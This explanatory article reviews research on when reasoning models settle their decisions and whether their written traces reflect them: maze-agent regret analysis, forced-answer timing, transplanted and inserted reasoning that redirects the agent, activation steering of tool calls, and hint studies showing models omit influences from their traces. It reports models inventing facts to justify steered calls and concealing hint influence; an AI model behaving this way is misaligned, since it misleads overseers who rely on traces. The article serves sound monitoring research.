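An agent can know where it is and still move badly. To distinguish poor choices from mistakes about location, Okcu and colleagues also estimated which squares the agent valued. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that best explain the agent's choices. If the agent usually goes up from a certain square, for instance, the method gives the square above a higher value than the alternatives.

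Regret is the value that an agent gives up by not taking a better action. Write *V(s, a)* for the inferred value of the state that move *a* leads to from state *s*. Let E stand for the average over all the states the agent might be in, weighted by the probabilities that the probes assign. The expected regret of move *a* is then

E[max V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)],

where *a′* ranges over the four moves. This compares the agent's move with the best move for each possible state. The researchers split it into two parts:

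belief-action gap = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

value of perfect information = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)].

The belief-action gap is what the agent loses by not making the best move given its uncertain belief. The value of perfect information is what it would gain by learning its exact state before choosing. In a constructed example from the paper, the agent moves right, which is worth 2.47 on average. Moving up, the best move given its belief, would be worth 3.95, and an agent that learned its position first would average 5.34. The belief-action gap is therefore 1.48 and the value of perfect information is 1.39, for a total regret of 2.87.

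These are the averages for the real decisions:

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret (the sum) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less sharp. Total regret reflects only part of this change, because a 0.100 rise in the value of information cancelled half of the 0.199 fall in the gap. Reasoning apparently helped the agent choose a move more than it helped it work out where it was.

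That reading depends on the inferred values, which explain the agent's behaviour rather poorly. On new states, they predicted 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Moves that the values don't explain will look like mistakes, whatever the agent believes, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the values fit better after reasoning. Before it had written anything, the agent also tended to move to the right, so part of the initial gap could reflect a habit rather than a failure to act on a belief.

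Arghal and colleagues' results also point more to faulty beliefs as the source of the agent's errors. On average across their grids, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the map that the probe decoded, so these moves look like sensible responses to an imprecise picture of the grid.

### Halfway through the trace

Okcu and colleagues cut off the reasoning trace for each of 1,276 decisions at up to 80 places to find out when the agent settled on a move. At each place, they added text asking for an immediate answer and recorded the probability of each move. The commitment point is the earliest place after which the most probable move never changes.

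| Event | Median position in the trace |
|---|---|
| The agent first mentions a move as an option | 30% |
| Its preferred move stops changing | 49% |
| The probability of that move stays above 0.8 | 65% |

The agent changed its preferred move six times on average before committing, then typically wrote another 524 tokens. The researchers could identify a written commitment in 753 of the decisions. In all but one of those (99.87%), the preferred move had settled before the written commitment, by a median of 523 tokens.

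This figure is less striking than it looks because a written commitment, as defined, comes late in the trace. The committing sentence had to state a conclusion and name the final move, and no later sentence could mention a different move. An agent that writes "UP looks best", then considers LEFT and returns to UP, commits in writing only when it returns. In only 37.0% of decisions, the agent's preference settled before it had mentioned any move as an option. More often, its preference settled while it was discussing moves.

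The content of the traces changed around the same point. Before commitment, gpt-oss-20b described the grid in 68% of its sentences and worked on the problem in 25%. After commitment, those shares were 29% and 45%. Without being told to, the model wrote something like an Observe passage first, and its choice settled as it moved on to working out a route.

Changes in the agent's preferred move rarely coincided with changes in how accurately it described its surroundings. The researchers stopped 46 of the traces after each sentence and asked the model six questions: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers were correct both before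 and after.

However, the questions cover only the agent's immediate surroundings. An agent may work out that the corridor on its left leads to a dead end and change its move without changing any of the six answers. When the agent can see the whole maze, most of the difficulty lies in this kind of planning. Still, the result suggests that an accurate Observe passage wouldn't be enough to prevent bad moves. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but had still chosen to walk into it.

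### What a forced answer measures

All of these timings come from forced answers. A forced answer shows what the model would do if it had to stop reasoning there, which isn't quite the same as what it has decided. The added text pushes the model to pick an answer, even if it would otherwise have left the choice open.

Nobody can identify the commitment point until the trace is complete. Even when the probability of the eventual move had passed 0.9, the preferred move changed later in 8.9% of cases. Okcu and colleagues also followed only one continuation from each cut. If they had let the model continue ten times from its commitment point, its preferred move might have changed in some of those runs.

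Cutting a trace very early has another problem, because the forced answer may reflect how the model behaves without reasoning rather than an early version of its reasoned decision. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B decided when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Without reasoning, it interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it interrupted at 23.2% of them but missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. The lean towards moving right in the maze may also be a habit the model shows when it doesn't reason.

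Forced answers near the end of a trace are more trustworthy. At the last cut, the forced move matched the agent's real move in every decision.

### Early and late decisions on other tasks

How early a model settles on a choice depends heavily on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of the trace. They counted how often the answer stayed the same from first to last.

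| Forced answer never changed | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Questions with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

Their headline figures are that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change. Both numbers appear to leave out changes that were reversed within a few sentences. They are also averages over very different tasks. The model changed its answer on about four in five numeric questions, so its reasoning there was hardly an explanation of a decision it had already made.

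The tool result is the most relevant to agents, but it covers only the tool's name. A model might choose the tool immediately and still need its trace to find the right arguments, such as the museum's identifier in the OODA-Tool study.

Task difficulty also affects when the decision forms. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They compared forced answers and probes with a monitor, a separate language model that identified which answer the trace so far pointed to. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start of the trace, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the monitor improved together as the trace progressed.

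The researchers measured this by comparing how quickly the answer became predictable from the text and from the activations as the trace went on. A difference near zero means that the two rates were about the same. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so that model's text lagged somewhat behind its activations even on the hard questions.

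One of DeepSeek-R1's traces shows a real change of mind. The question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code, and both the probe's reading and the text first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. Both switched when the trace reached the difference between the two versions. More generally, Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realization were more than twice as common per step in traces where the probe was less confident. Phrases like "wait" seem to carry some information about the model's uncertainty, though the researchers found that shifts in the activations did not consistently come before or after the corresponding shifts in the text.

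In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, the model from the maze, on mathematics, logic and science questions. It settled on an answer after 43% to 68% of its trace, depending on the test, which is consistent with the halfway point in the maze. Another model, gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, often settled after only 13% to 23%.

Scalena and colleagues describe the transition as sharp, whereas Okcu and colleagues saw preferences settle gradually. For gpt-oss-20b, the sentence that most raised the model's confidence typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the next most important one. But Scalena and colleagues made a sharp jump easier to find in two ways. They defined the commitment boundary as the largest single jump in confidence, not the last change of answer, and they dropped traces in which the model was right without reasoning or in which reasoning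 added little confidence.

Their most useful test altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems, either before or after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after it has little or no effect on the answer, but their table is less clear-cut. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, even though the reasoning that had first produced them was unaltered. The researchers acknowledge that the later text may have uses their method can't detect, and they didn't test any agents.

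Two other studies show how widely the timing of a model's decision can vary. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its usual reasoned answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the answer built up gradually. Of the problems a model eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 5% after its first step.

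### Transplanted reasoning and inserted sentences

Timing alone can't show whether the text influences the choice. To test this in the maze, Okcu and colleagues gave the agent the prompt from one decision and the beginning of a trace from another, in which the agent had made a different move. They used 396 mismatched pairs, cut the trace at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length, and then forced the agent to answer.

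The move from the borrowed reasoning received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the trace was cut. The agent's original move from that prompt received only 0.13 to 0.17. The result for the earliest cut is the most surprising, since an agent has rarely settled on a move 10% of the way through a trace. The start of a trace mostly describes the grid, so the agent may have adopted a false description of its position and chosen a move to fit. If so, an agent can act on its written observations even when the correct ones are in its input. Telling the agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning switched its choice to the intended action in only 1.0% of cases.

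A single sentence could also be enough. At 240 points in the agent's own traces, the researchers added a sentence in which the agent appeared to look at the grid again and conclude that its second choice was "the correct move". The effect depended on how strongly it already favoured its eventual move:

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Agent switched to the inserted move |
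|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form, which named no move, changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. The agent was therefore responding to the sentence's content, not just to an interruption.

This experiment probably overstates how easily a sentence could mislead the agent in normal use. The researchers forced an answer immediately after the insertion, so the agent could not check the claim against the grid. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models tend to copy an answer stated in a finished trace, even though they work towards answers step by step when writing their own. The agent may have copied the inserted "the correct move here is UP" in the same way. This objection applies less to the transplants at the 10% cut, because a trace has rarely stated a conclusion by then.

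### Editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the move without changing the text. They edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could measure how firmly the agent favoured one move. Adding a direction associated with a particular move switched the agent to that move in 3.6% of cases, and a random direction of the same size did so just as often. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with those from another decision redirected the agent more often, but still in only 20.8% of cases.

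The failed edits don't show that the decision exists only in the text. The researchers had no edit that they already knew would work on this model, so they may have chosen the wrong layers, tokens or directions. Much of what the probe detected also correlated with the length of the trace. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the agent's decisiveness, while a baseline that used trace length reached 0.64.

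Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with the decision to call a tool. A probe could predict whether Qwen3-4B or GLM-Z1-9B would make a call from activations before the first word of reasoning. Its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The probe may partly be detecting features of the prompt rather than a decision. One of the benchmarks, When2Call, includes requests that come with no tools, and a probe that detected the empty list would predict those cases correctly.

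The researchers' edits to the model's activations are better evidence. They took the average activation before tool calls, subtracted the average activation before other responses, and added or removed this difference while the model worked. At the strongest settings, this reversed 11% to 79% of choices, while a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* also reports that editing activations can reverse a model's choice to call a tool.

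One request was to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without the edit, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With the edit, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. When the researchers pushed this model towards calling a tool on When2Call, two judge models gave the same classification to 58 of the reversed choices. In 53 of those, the new trace contained invented facts, values or user wishes to support the call.

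Esakkiraja and colleagues treat this as a sign that the trace justifies a decision made before it. But their results for Qwen3-4B also fit a larger role for the trace:

| Choices reversed by the strongest edit | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, towards a call | 62% | 29% |
| When2Call, away from a call | 49% | 18% |
| BFCL, towards a call | 53% | 27% |
| BFCL, away from a call | 26% | 20% |

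The edit was more effective when the model reasoned in writing. If the trace only justified a choice that the edit had already determined, removing the trace should have made little difference. The edit may have biased the written reasoning, which then helped to change the choice, or thinking may simply have given the edit more tokens to act on. Either way, the method differs greatly from that of Okcu and colleagues, who edited a 12-token window and then forced an answer before the agent could write anything new.

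Different errors may also form at different times. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) used probes to detect needless calls by Qwen3-4B. The probes' average precision, which is higher when real errors rank nearer the top of the suspected cases, rose from 0.083 at the end of the prompt to 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. Failures to make a necessary call were much easier to detect from the prompt. Reasoning can apparently lead a model to make a needless call even when it seemed ready to answer correctly, which fits the rise in tool hallucination after models are trained to think first.

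### How a trace can matter and still mislead about timing

An agent's text can influence its choice even if the agent settles on that choice long before stating it. Suppose the shopping agent writes that kettle A costs $30 with delivery and kettle B costs $27. If it had to stop there, it would buy B. It then discusses reviews, the returns policy and whether to look at A again, and 500 tokens later it writes "I'll buy B".

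The prices in the text determined the agent's choice, and someone who changed them at that point could change the purchase. But a reader who takes the last line as the moment of decision will think the agent weighed the reviews and the returns policy before choosing, when these may have played no part. A terrible review of B might still have changed the choice, and if so, the later text was a real check that found no problem.

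In an OODA trace, then, the Decide passage may record a choice the agent already made during Orient or even Observe. Nobody has reported when an agent trained on the format makes its choice. A researcher could find out fairly easily by stopping the trace after each stage and forcing an action, then repeating the test with false prices in the Observe passage. The result might differ from the maze result, because that study used one model and a single fixed grid, on which the agent always saw everything it needed. An agent that has to gather information over many pages can't settle on a purchase before it has found the prices.

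### Influences that models leave out

A trace may also omit what influenced the choice. The usual test is to add a misleading hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and examine cases where the model gives the suggested answer. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that probably mattered. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used this test on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026) reports in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that the study found the models often failed to disclose the hint, with disclosure rates as low as 25%.

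Young then ran the test on 12 open models with six types of hint, and looked separately at the private thinking and the visible answer. These are the results for the 10,506 responses that gave the hint's wrong answer:

| Where hint-related words appear | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| In the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

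This result looks much better for the thinking text than the earlier study's did, but the two studies measured different things. Young searched for keywords, including everyday words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in thousands of tokens of thinking for other reasons. A mention of the professor would also count even if the model dismissed the opinion. However, some responses may have reached the wrong answer without being influenced by the hint, so a response that doesn't mention the hint isn't always hiding its influence. In a companion paper, Young found that the choice of classifier alone could change measured disclosure rates by up to 30 percentage points.

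The difference between the thinking and the visible answer is harder to dismiss, although the thinking's greater length must account for some of it. The share of responses with hint-related words only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 visible answers contained such a word.

Many current agents think privately before they write anything for a developer to read. If such an agent then fills in four OODA stages, the stages are more like Young's visible answers than like the thinking, and they could omit influences that appear in the thinking. A stage may also mention an influence without disclosing its effect on the decision. A shopping agent that copies "free delivery" from the badge into its Observe passage would pass a keyword test, but a reader couldn't learn from the trace that the badge decides what the agent buys.
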